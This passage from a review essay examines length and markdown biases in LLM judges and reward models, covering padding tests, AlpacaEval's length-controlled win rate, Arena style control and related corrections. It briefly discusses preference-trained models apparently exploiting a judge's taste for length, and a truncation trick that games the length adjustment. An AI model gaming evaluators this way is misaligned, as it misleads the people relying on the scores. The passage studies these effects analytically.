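Next they trained a chat model, over three rounds, to produce answers that such a reward model scored highly. The share of its answers with bold text rose from 0.4% to 26.9%, and the share with lists from 27.0% to 55.6%. Its scores on two maths tests and a coding test changed by less than four points. The added pairs can't explain the whole shift, because in a related experiment a reward model trained without them also made both features more common. During the same training, the chat model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. Some of that rise may come from the judge's preference for formatting, which controlling for length doesn't remove.

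### Padding and real completeness

Unlike the early tests, those published in 2026 separate length that adds nothing from length that makes an answer more complete. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested both on five judges between April and June 2025. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short answers, averaging 64 words, then expanded them to an average of 178 words by elaborating without adding new facts. For the completeness test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length at sentence boundaries.

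The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference. Soumik measured it with three prompts: a simple one that asked for a verdict with reasons, one that required step-by-step analysis first, and one that added a rubric and was used on each pair in both orders. The last column gives the share of the cut pairs in which the judge picked the complete answer under the simple prompt.

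| Judge | Padding score, simple prompt | Step-by-step | Step-by-step with rubric | Picked the complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

All five judges recognised a more complete answer, so choosing the longer answer was often right, but they differed in how they treated padding. From the simple prompt, Soumik concludes that the Llama and Gemini judges favour length regardless of quality, while Claude and GPT-4o are more sensitive to quality. The result for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro is clear enough, but the evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers is weak. Its score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, and if a judge never declared a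 tie, chance alone could easily produce a score of 0.2 in either direction. When the prompt required step-by-step reasoning, Claude leaned slightly towards the longer answer instead, and GPT-4o went from neutral to clearly preferring it. The rubric covers completeness and depth of reasoning, which resemble some of the aspects that Lin and colleagues asked their judge to score, so a judge that is neutral under a simple prompt may not be neutral under theirs.

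Another flaw in the test is that in 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so the longer answer in them is the original rather than a padded version.

### Judges of 2026 mark padding down

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran a larger padding test on newer judges. Each of their 500 maths and science questions had two equally correct and complete answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both answers, then padded the clearer answer in some runs and the other in the rest. The judges had instructions to ignore length.

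Judges sometimes change their verdict when they see the same prompt twice. Lukassen and colleagues therefore subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after padding. They called a judge biased only if the lower end of the 95% interval for this difference was above five percentage points.

| Judges | Biased when the worse answer is padded | Biased when the better answer is padded |
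|---|---|---|
| Two from 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o) | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Five from 2026 (Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

All five current judges penalise padding, so they go wrong when the better answer is padded. Zheng and colleagues described the reverse bias, in which judges reward padding and go wrong when the worse answer is padded. Most earlier tests padded only the worse answer, which would have made these five judges appear unbiased.

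Calling the judges "biased" is debatable. The better answer was better only because it was clearer and more coherent, and padding damages both qualities, so it may no longer have been better after padding. If so, the judges were right to change their verdicts. Either way, current judges don't seem to reward filler, at least on questions with definite answers and when told to ignore length. Soumik's judges were older, were not told to ignore length under the simple prompt, and compared answers to a wider range of questions, including creative writing. The text added to those answers was also elaboration, which a judge can more easily mistake for substance.

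Other tests also suggest that judges have improved since the early ones. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) scores susceptibility to a length bias, where lower is better, and reports 66.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether padding could hide a mistake. GPT-4o wrote a correct answer of three to five sentences and a second version with a planted error, then padded the flawed version to about twice its length. Seven judges, all from 2025 or earlier, had to pick the correct answer both before and after the padding. On the full set of 2,092 items, most judges scored above 90% on most of the study's measures. On 245 hard items, the best and worst judges were 74.1 points apart on the padding test.

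That spread overstates how much the judges differ in length bias. A judge that misses the error in the unpadded version fails the item regardless of the padding, and the judges were 79.9 points apart in spotting factual errors on the same hard items. At least one of these judges had also already got each hard item wrong.

Li and colleagues planted errors in answers from one model instead of padding answers from existing tests such as MT-Bench. They explain that the two answers in an MT-Bench comparison come from different models, so they already differ in style, and people chose between them partly on that basis. Rewriting one answer mixes the new difference with the existing ones and may make the original human verdict wrong.

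### Markdown and a small human baseline

To test formatting, Soumik showed the judges 50 pairs with the same content, one version in markdown and one in plain prose, and showed each pair in both orders. The markdown score works like the padding score, so +1 means the judge always chose markdown. Two people, one of them Soumik, also judged 30 of the pairs. The last two columns show how often the judges and the people chose each version in those 30 pairs.

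| Judge | Markdown score, all topics | Maths and reasoning | Creative writing | Chose markdown | Chose prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | 53% | 40% |
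| Two people | | | | 57% | 43% |

Four of the five judges chose markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did, while GPT-4o chose it about as often as the people. The 17-point gap, for Llama, understates its preference because Llama declared a tie on about a quarter of the pairs, while neither person declared any. When Llama did choose, it chose markdown 22 times out of 23. Excluding ties, GPT-4o chose markdown 16 times out of 28, or 57%, the same share as the people.

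Length bias and format bias need separate tests because a judge can have one without the other, and a prompt that reduces one can increase the other. Under the simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 strongly preferred markdown but had no preference for padding. Making the judges reason step by step reduced the markdown score to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude, but the same instruction pushed Claude and GPT-4o towards preferring longer answers.

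The evidence is too thin to support Soumik's reading of the gap between judges and people as proof that the preference is a bias and not a response to better readability. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance, and the 95% margin of error on their combined figure is about 13 points. One of them had designed the study. A third volunteer chose the first answer every time, and Soumik left those choices out. The people also saw finished headings, bullets and bold type, whereas a language model receives the asterisks and hash signs as characters. Even so, three judges were well above 70%, the top of the human range.

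The breakdown by topic suggests that part of the preference for markdown may be justified. Headings and lists are more useful in a technical explanation than in a story, and most of the judges' preferences follow that pattern. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude judged markdown better on every maths question, and it's hard to believe they were right every time. With only ten questions per topic, the differences between topics are rough estimates.

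### A near-zero length correlation in 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reached a very different conclusion about length. They audited 21 judges, from GPT-4o to models released in March 2026, on the 2,391 human-rated comparisons in MT-Bench. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the verdict was below 0.011.

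The group includes all five of Soumik's judges. Llama 3.3-70B had the strongest preference for padding in Soumik's test, but its correlation here is only 0.0011. Claude Sonnet 4, which had the lowest padding score, has a correlation of 0.0035. Both sets of results can be right, because Norman and colleagues didn't edit any answers. The answers in each pair come from different models and differ in accuracy, relevance and much else. If those differences decide most verdicts, a preference that only matters between nearly equal answers will hardly affect the correlation. A judge that reacts to length could also show no correlation if it rewards fuller answers in some pairs and marks down rambling ones in others.

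The 21 figures are also a little odd because they are all positive and very close to zero, between 0.0004 and 0.0103. With 2,391 pairs, a judge that ignored length would typically still show a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative, by chance. Judges that see the same pairs will produce similar figures, but this cluster is unusually tight, and the way the correlation was calculated may be part of the reason. Norman and colleagues caution that they used one prompt and switched off or limited the reasoning of models that normally reason before answering. They still recommend that people who validate judges stop giving length bias a prominent place under standard prompts, but a correlation of this kind can't support that recommendation.

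A correlation can mislead in the other direction too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compares two versions of Gemma, Google's open model, that scored the same texts differently. Length and style were the strongest visible correlates of the gap between their scores. An editing model then shortened 24 of the texts by about a third while keeping every technical claim and number. The gap changed by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.21, so length had not been causing it. (The two versions could still share a length bias, since the test looked only at the difference between them.)

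### One bullet, and the danger of faulty test items

The smallest edit in this literature is a single bullet. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, gave three judges the same answer twice, once plain and once with a bullet mark in front, and asked which was more faithful to a source text. The figures are the share of choices that went to the bulleted version:

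| Judge | One- or two-word answers, English | One- or two-word answers, Turkish | Answers of 16 words or more, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24% | 43% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 89% | 65% |

This test has little in common with Soumik's besides markdown, so these figures don't necessarily contradict the strong markdown preference of the Gemini judges there. Putting a bullet in front of a single line doesn't organise it or make the answer more faithful. The judges had to choose one version, and the order was always the same, so a judge that found no difference and defaulted to one position would appear to have a strong preference for or against bullets. That could explain Gemini's zeros. The change with length is also hard to interpret, because the short and long Turkish answers came largely from different models. Still, the result shows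 that a preference measured on very short answers may not hold for answers of normal length.

Ballı mainly discusses a mistake in building the test. A setting meant to limit the judges' replies to a few characters also cut off the answers that one model was generating for the test. As a result, GLM appeared much worse at recognising a faithful answer in Turkish (64%) than in English (96%). The gap remained when Ballı increased the test from 50 items to 500, and a further experiment with a different generating model seemed to explain it. Ballı found the fault only by reading the items. Of the supposedly false answers, 81% were the beginning of a phrase like "Of course", and another 12% were copies of the correct answer. With the setting corrected, GLM chose the right answer every time.

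Tests of length and format also usually rely on a model to write the edited versions, and these edits can go wrong in the same way. Some of Soumik's expansions came out shorter, and Zhang and colleagues' reformatted answer was missing a sentence. A large sample doesn't help if the edits don't make the intended change.

### From edited answers to restyled demonstrations

An edited pair shows how a judge reacts when someone changes the style of a finished answer. Restyling a demonstration happens before the model answers, so it changes what the model writes, and some of that change is real improvement. A markdown score of 0.76 therefore doesn't mean that formatting produced 76% of any gain in URIAL's results.

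Format also matters more when two answers are close in quality. Lukassen and colleagues tested decision models, a type of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of text, and found that most of their edits mainly reversed verdicts the model had been unsure about. If LLM judges behave similarly, a preference for lists could explain RIDE's smallest leads over URIAL much more easily than URIAL's large gain on Llama-2-70B.

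The choice of judge also matters. Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o, which had almost no preference for markdown in Soumik's test, so layout is a less likely explanation for RIDE's gains than it would be with a Gemini judge. GPT-4o did favour padding when it had to reason step by step, so length remains a possible explanation. Lin and colleagues used an earlier GPT-4, which may have shared the preferences of GPT-4 Turbo, the closest model in Zhang and colleagues' test. GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured bold text and affirmative openings. Both inferences are tentative, because Soumik's and Zhang and colleagues' tests put two versions side by side, while Lin and colleagues and Hua and colleagues had the judge score one answer at a time from 1 to 5. A judge that prefers the bulleted version in a direct comparison might give both versions a 4 when it scores them separately.

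A better test, which neither team ran, would be to strip the greetings, lists and bold text from the answers a base model wrote with URIAL, keep every point, and have the same judge score them again. The drop in score would estimate how much of the gain came from presentation alone.

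## Adjusting a judge's win rate for length

Editing answers takes work and often changes more than their length. The usual alternative is to leave the answers and verdicts alone and correct the score afterwards. Dubois and colleagues did this for AlpacaEval in April 2024 by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts, estimating how much of each verdict was associated with length, and removing that part. The resulting length-controlled win rate removes most of GPT-4 Turbo's gain from being told to write at length. It also removes some improvements that people still see when the answers are of similar length, and it becomes unreliable when nearly all of one model's answers are longer than the other's.

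### The formula

AlpacaEval at that time used GPT-4 Turbo both as the judge and as the fixed baseline. Let $z_m$ and $z_b$ be the answers of the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$ to one of the 805 instructions, $x$. Dubois and colleagues modelled the judge's probability that $z_m$ is better as:

$$q = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

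The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to 50% and positive numbers to more than 50%. The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some questions being harder for the baseline than others ($\gamma_x$), and for models differing in how much they benefit from that. The adjustment removes the length term but keeps the instruction term, because a question's difficulty doesn't depend on the tested model's style.

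To calculate the length term, Dubois and colleagues divide the difference in length between the two answers by the standard deviation of that difference over all the questions. They don't subtract the average difference first, so the value is zero only when the two answers are equally long. They then apply the tanh function, which limits the result to between −1 and 1. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96 and three become 0.995. The first few hundred extra characters can therefore change the predicted verdict considerably, while further ones have little effect.

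To get the controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero for every question and average what is left:

$$\text{controlled win rate} = 100 \cdot E_x\big[\text{logistic}(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x)\big]$$

In an example with invented numbers, the tested model is somewhat worse than the baseline (−0.4), its length coefficient $\phi$ is 0.9, its answer is one standard deviation longer, and the instruction term is zero.

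| | Actual lengths | Equal lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Length term | 0.9 × 0.76 = 0.69 | 0 |
| Instruction term | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.29 | −0.40 |
| Predicted win rate | 57% | 40% |

The longer answer turns a model that would lose into one that wins.

Dubois and colleagues first fit the formula jointly across all the models on the leaderboard to get the difficulty of each instruction. They then hold those values fixed and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model never changes the scores of the old ones. The result still behaves like a win rate, in that a baseline compared with itself scores exactly 50%, and swapping the two models turns a score of 40% into 60%.

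Each model has its own length coefficient, so the method applies no fixed penalty per extra word. Long answers lower a model's score only if the model also tended to do better on the questions where its answers were longer relative to the baseline's. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) attributes one model's low AlpacaEval score to the length correction, because its answers were about 200 characters longer than another model's. That may be right, but the extra length alone doesn't establish it.

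### What the control did to the scores

Dubois and colleagues ran their experiment with concise and detailed prompts on six models, and compared the raw and the controlled win rates.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Controlled, concise | Controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
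| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between the two instructions shrank from 41.4 points to 9.7, and for Mixtral it almost disappeared. The other four rows show less improvement. The gap for the older GPT-4 fell only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly. Controlled scores for these models are higher, so the same gap is smaller in proportion. The paper's summary figure is also proportional. It reports that the normalised spread across concise, ordinary and detailed prompts fell from about 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out something the user needed.

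The second test was agreement with Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (1 would mean identical rankings). The improvement had a bootstrap p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

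Later comparisons found lower figures. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark, reports a correlation of 0.92 for the controlled win rate on 20 leading models. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, reports rank correlations with the Arena's ranking for hard English prompts on another set of 14 models. The correlation was 0.960 for the raw win rate and 0.924 for the controlled one. With only 14 models, a few swapped places in the ranking can produce a difference that size.

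Rank correlations are also poor at telling methods apart when the models are close in ability. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) ran AlpacaEval's judging prompt with a newer judge, GPT-5.4 nano, on 20 models from more recent Arena votes and found a correlation of 0.73 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.91). That test had no length control, but the improvement from 0.94 to 0.98 is much smaller than the width of that interval. Agreement with the Arena is also an imperfect goal, because voters have style preferences of their own.

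The models that gained most from the adjustment wrote short answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, and its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, moving it up 20 places. Claude 3 Opus, which averaged 1,388 characters, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The models that lost most were open models trained on preferences, such as a Snorkel version of Mistral that averaged 2,616 characters and fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues suggest that such models had been exploiting the judge's preference for length. Average length alone doesn't determine the size of the correction, though. Another version of GPT-4 averaged 1,365 characters and gained 14.6 points, while Guanaco-7B, which averaged 1,364 and lost 97% of its comparisons, gained nothing.

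### Over-correction

The regression counts any link between length and winning as an effect of length, but a longer answer may win because it is more complete. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges graded answers against a list of criteria. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 depending on the judge. Yet the answers came from two families of writers, one averaging about 230 characters and the other about 520, and the families had nearly identical mean scores, 0.875 and 0.868. The longer answer to a given question usually met more of the criteria, so an adjustment based on the within-question link would have removed credit for completeness. AlpacaEval's judge has no such list, so it may well favor length itself too, but the regression can't separate that preference from a preference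 for completeness.

Hu et al. base a critique of length control on this point. They divide an answer's quality into "information mass", the amount of information in it, and "desirability", which covers everything that doesn't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. They estimate information mass by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the answer is given the question. When they repeated GPT-4 Turbo's answer three times in a row, the information mass stayed the same and the tripled answer won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Information mass and win rate both rose from concise to ordinary to detailed answers. Hu et al. conclude that length affects the verdict mainly through the amount of information in the answer.

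The experiments support the weaker claim that length without new information doesn't help. The theory is hard to refute because Hu et al. never measure desirability separately. Answers of about 900 words won less often than answers of about 700, despite containing more information by the paper's measure, and Hu et al. attributed this to a loss of desirability.

Hu et al. propose AdapAlpaca as an alternative to the regression. It compares each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five baseline answers to each AlpacaEval question, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words, and the judge uses the one from the same band as the tested answer. Hu et al. also had 25 people from the technology industry, all with expertise in language models, judge answers against both the standard baseline and the length-matched one. Three models wrote the tested answers under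 three instructions: to be concise, to be detailed, or to follow a "Quality Enhancement" prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Model and instruction | People, original baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, controlled | People, matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, quality | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |
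| Llama-3-70B, concise | 5.7 | 11.1 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3-70B, detailed | 46.1 | 50.8 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, quality | 53.5 | 56.5 | 42.6 | 51.6 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, concise | 9.2 | 13.2 | 31.0 | 8.6 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, detailed | 45.5 | 42.7 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, quality | 46.6 | 48.9 | 40.6 | 43.2 |

Against the original baseline, the raw win rate was closer to people's verdicts than the length-controlled one in all nine rows. The average gap was 3.9 points for the raw rate and 13.6 for the controlled rate. Hu et al. take this as proof that the controlled rate is badly aligned with human preference. That isn't quite fair, because the controlled rate is a prediction for answers of equal length, and these people saw answers of unequal length.

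The last column is a better test, and the controlled rate does only moderately well on it. For detailed answers, it came within 3.4 points of people's verdicts. For the quality prompt, it was too low each time, by 2.6 to 9.5 points. An ordinary GPT-4 Turbo answer scores 50% by definition, and the quality prompt raised the raw rate to 70.2%. The length control removed the whole gain, but people who compared the answers with others of similar length still preferred them 58.9% of the time. So the control probably removed some real improvement.

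The concise rows look worst, with controlled win rates of 25.7% and 31.0% where people gave 7.2% and 8.6%. This is partly because there are two reasonable ways to compare answers at "equal length", and they give very different results. AdapAlpaca shortens the baseline to match the concise answer, while Dubois and colleagues estimate how the tested model would do if it wrote as much as the baseline. Without any special instruction, Llama-3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B had raw win rates of 34.3% and 28.3%, and the controlled rates for their concise answers are much closer to those than to the human rates.

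AdapAlpaca can also be used to measure how much of a gain remains after matching answers for length. Hu et al. scored three sizes of the TÜLU 2 model before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training made answers 39% to 45% longer and raised the raw win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points for the 7B, 13B and 70B models. Against length-matched baselines, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, or 68% to 84% of the raw gains. The matching is loose, though, because a 210-word answer and a 390-word answer fall into the same band. A baseline written to a word limit may also differ from the original in more than length.

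### When one model is nearly always longer

A regression can separate length from quality only if length varies. If every answer from a model were longer than the baseline's by the same amount, the length term would be constant, and any split of the model's advantage between length and quality would fit the data equally well. The tanh makes this worse by mapping length differences of two and four standard deviations to almost the same value.

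Dubois and colleagues showed how a developer could abuse the length adjustment. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a regression without safeguards predicted 25.9%, because it assumed that the model would win everywhere at normal length, as it had with the intact answers. They therefore added a mild penalty on large length coefficients, which reduced the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. With the penalty, the regression tends to attribute unclear differences to the model rather than to length, so a model whose answers are all longer probably keeps part of an advantage it owes to length.

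Some figures from Hu et al. may show the same weakness without any cheating. They scored GPT-4 Turbo's answers from each of the five word bands against its ordinary answers, which average 364 words:

| Average words | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

The control works well over the first four bands, where it reduces a range of 50 points to about 10. In the last band, the raw win rate falls by 4 points and the controlled rate by 18. Answers of 800 to 1,000 words are nearly always far longer than the baseline's, so the regression has few pairs of similar length to fit. It's also possible that GPT-4 Turbo pads its answers when it has to write that much, and that the drop in the controlled rate reflects this.

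In Lin and colleagues' test of Llama-2-7B, answers averaged 87 words with plain examples and 200 with URIAL's restyled ones. Against a 364-word baseline, the length-controlled win rate would predict how both sets of answers would do at a length that neither prompt usually produces. That prediction could be much too high for a base model that starts to repeat itself in longer answers.

No statistical method can reliably separate the effect of length from that of quality when the better output is almost always the longer one. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output built to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. The study then generated new outputs to a set word count to reverse which one was longer, but still concluded that it could not separate length bias from quality, because writing to a target length may itself change the quality.

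### Markdown and the measure of length

Length control corrects for markdown only to the extent that longer answers also have more of it. Dubois and colleagues say that the regression can include other terms, and *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* added some for Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 hard prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Its regression has terms for length and for the density of headings, bold text and lists, following the style control that Chatbot Arena applies to human votes.

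Arena-Hard-Auto also measures length differently from AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval's formula uses the difference in tokens, so it treats answers of 500 and 520 tokens the same as answers of 20 and 40. Arena-Hard-Auto divides that difference by the two answers' combined length, which gives 0.02 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, before a final rescaling. Dividing by the total makes more sense for short answers, where 20 tokens can double the content.

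The results for Llama-3.1-70B under five system prompts show what the added terms do:

| Instruction to the model | Average tokens | Raw score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| As much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| As much markdown as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Never use markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| Be chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |

With the control, the 9-point gain from asking for detail disappeared, as did most of the 7-point penalty for avoiding markdown. No instruction beat the ordinary answers of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-3.5 Turbo either. Oddly, asking for more markdown barely changed the raw score, but the control lowered it by 10 points. Heavy markdown may have made the answers worse in other ways, with the judge's preference for markdown hiding the damage in the raw score. Or the judge may have stopped rewarding markdown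 at such densities while the regression kept subtracting for it. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Simpler controls

WildBench adjusts for length with a simple rule instead of a regression. Its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, rates an answer as much better, slightly better, tied, slightly worse or much worse than its rival. If the slightly better answer is more than $K$ characters longer, the win becomes a tie. Lin and colleagues tried several values of $K$ and chose 500, which agreed best with human votes. The rule is easy to follow and can be checked on a single comparison. But it turns a slight win into a tie whether the longer answer is really better or only padded, and it leaves "much better" verdicts unchanged however long the answer. It also made little difference to how well the main WildBench score correlated with the Arena. The rank correlation was 0.978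 without the rule and 0.974 with it, while another measure of correlation rose from 0.973 to 0.976.

Another option is to keep only pairs of about equal length. *reWordBench* (2025) compared the outputs of two systems only where they differed by three tokens or fewer. The improved system still won 58%, 57% and 52% of comparisons in three settings. This method needs no assumption about how length affects the judge, but it left only 100 to 250 pairs in each setting. The margin of error is therefore at least 6 points, and the 52% could easily be chance. The remaining pairs may also come from unusual questions, such as those with short factual answers.

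Dubois and colleagues tested two more ideas from AlpacaEval's users. One averages the win rate on questions where the model's answer is longer with the win rate on questions where it is shorter. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. Both reduced the effect of asking for detail, though less than the regression did, and their correlations with the Arena were 0.95 and 0.96. Averaging was very easy to cheat, since the truncation trick raised the score by 40.8 points. The trick raised the score by only 3.6 points when dividing by length, compared with 8.5 for the regression, but the result of the division is no longer a true win rate.

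None of these methods applies directly to ratings from 1 to 5, which Lin and colleagues used to score URIAL. For such ratings, a researcher can include length in an ordinary linear regression. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) does this with terms for the method, the model and the length, and takes each method's score with the length term set to zero. Unlike AlpacaEval's formula, this regression assumes that an extra word changes every method's score by the same amount. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) uses a smooth curve instead of a straight line to estimate the score that a reward model gives a typical answer of each length, then subtracts that estimate from each answer's score.

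*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) shows how much adjusting for length can matter. The study removed features linked to empathy from Google's Gemma model and used GPT-4o to score the answers. The cognitive empathy score fell by 0.40, but GPT-4o gave an extra 0.0067 points per word. With length and prompt held fixed, the fall was only 0.13, with an interval that included zero. The paper acknowledges that length is a mediator here, and relied instead on a trained classifier whose scores didn't increase with length but still fell. Restyling studies could also check their results with a measure that doesn't favor longer answers.

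### Correcting towards people, and newer judges

If people also value some of the extra length, it might be better to match the judge's preference for length to theirs than to remove it. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses features of the answers to bring a judge's verdicts closer to human ones, rather than removing the features' effect entirely. In its tests this improved the predicted probabilities, though accuracy rose clearly on only one of two datasets. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes estimating a judge's error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group's results, and then combining them. Both approaches need human labels, which LLM judges were meant to reduce the need for, and both inherit any bias in those labels.

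Removing the length trend from a judge's scores may work about as well as more elaborate statistics. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) compared this correction with a joint regression, which estimates quality and bias together. With the full data, the two did equally well at finding the best candidates. Showing the judge each pair in both orders, the standard remedy for favouring the first answer, did not change its length preference.

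A length coefficient also applies only to the judge and kind of task it was fitted on. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking on one set of medical questions, and of 3.00 places in six-turn conversations from another. A new judge needs a new fit, and Lushtaku and colleagues note that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which several benchmarks relied on. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges still chose the longer of two summaries in about 74% of decided pairs, although the average difference was only 13 or 14 words. But the five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalized padding. For such a judge, the length coefficient could be negative, and setting the length term to zero would then raise a long-winded model's score.

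## What human raters reward

How much to correct an LLM judge for length depends partly on whether people reward length too. The largest source of evidence is the votes on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Longer answers win more of those votes, and so do answers with lists, headings and bold text, though by a smaller margin. A few studies with tighter controls have similar results. It is much harder to tell whether such answers serve people better or only persuade them.

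### How Arena adjusts votes for style

To turn the votes into a ranking, Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a single strength score, $\beta$. The probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \text{logistic}(\beta_A - \beta_B)$$

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control in August 2024. (LMSYS is the research group that then ran the site.) It adds terms for the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages:

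$$P(\text{A wins}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big)$$

Here $z_f$ is the difference in feature $f$, and $\gamma_f$ is its coefficient. The regression fits the strengths and the coefficients together, so the new strengths estimate how the models would rank if their answers had the same length and amount of markdown.

Unlike AlpacaEval's length control, Arena's regression uses the same coefficients for all models. A model that writes longer answers than its opponents therefore loses points, whether or not it gained any votes from the length.

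For each style feature, such as length or number of lists, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their total, as Arena-Hard-Auto does, and then standardises the result. Each coefficient is therefore the change in the log-odds of winning for a lead of one standard deviation. The length coefficient of 0.249 raises the odds by 28%, which turns an even match into about 56% to 44%. That equals 43 points on the usual rating scale, where 400 points mean tenfold odds.

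The table gives the coefficients and the share of votes that an answer one standard deviation ahead would win against an equal opponent.

| Feature | Coefficient, all four features | Vote share | Coefficient, length left out | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | | |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 0.111 | 52.8% |
| Headings | 0.024 | 50.6% | 0.044 | 51.1% |
| Bold | 0.019 | 50.5% | 0.056 | 51.4% |

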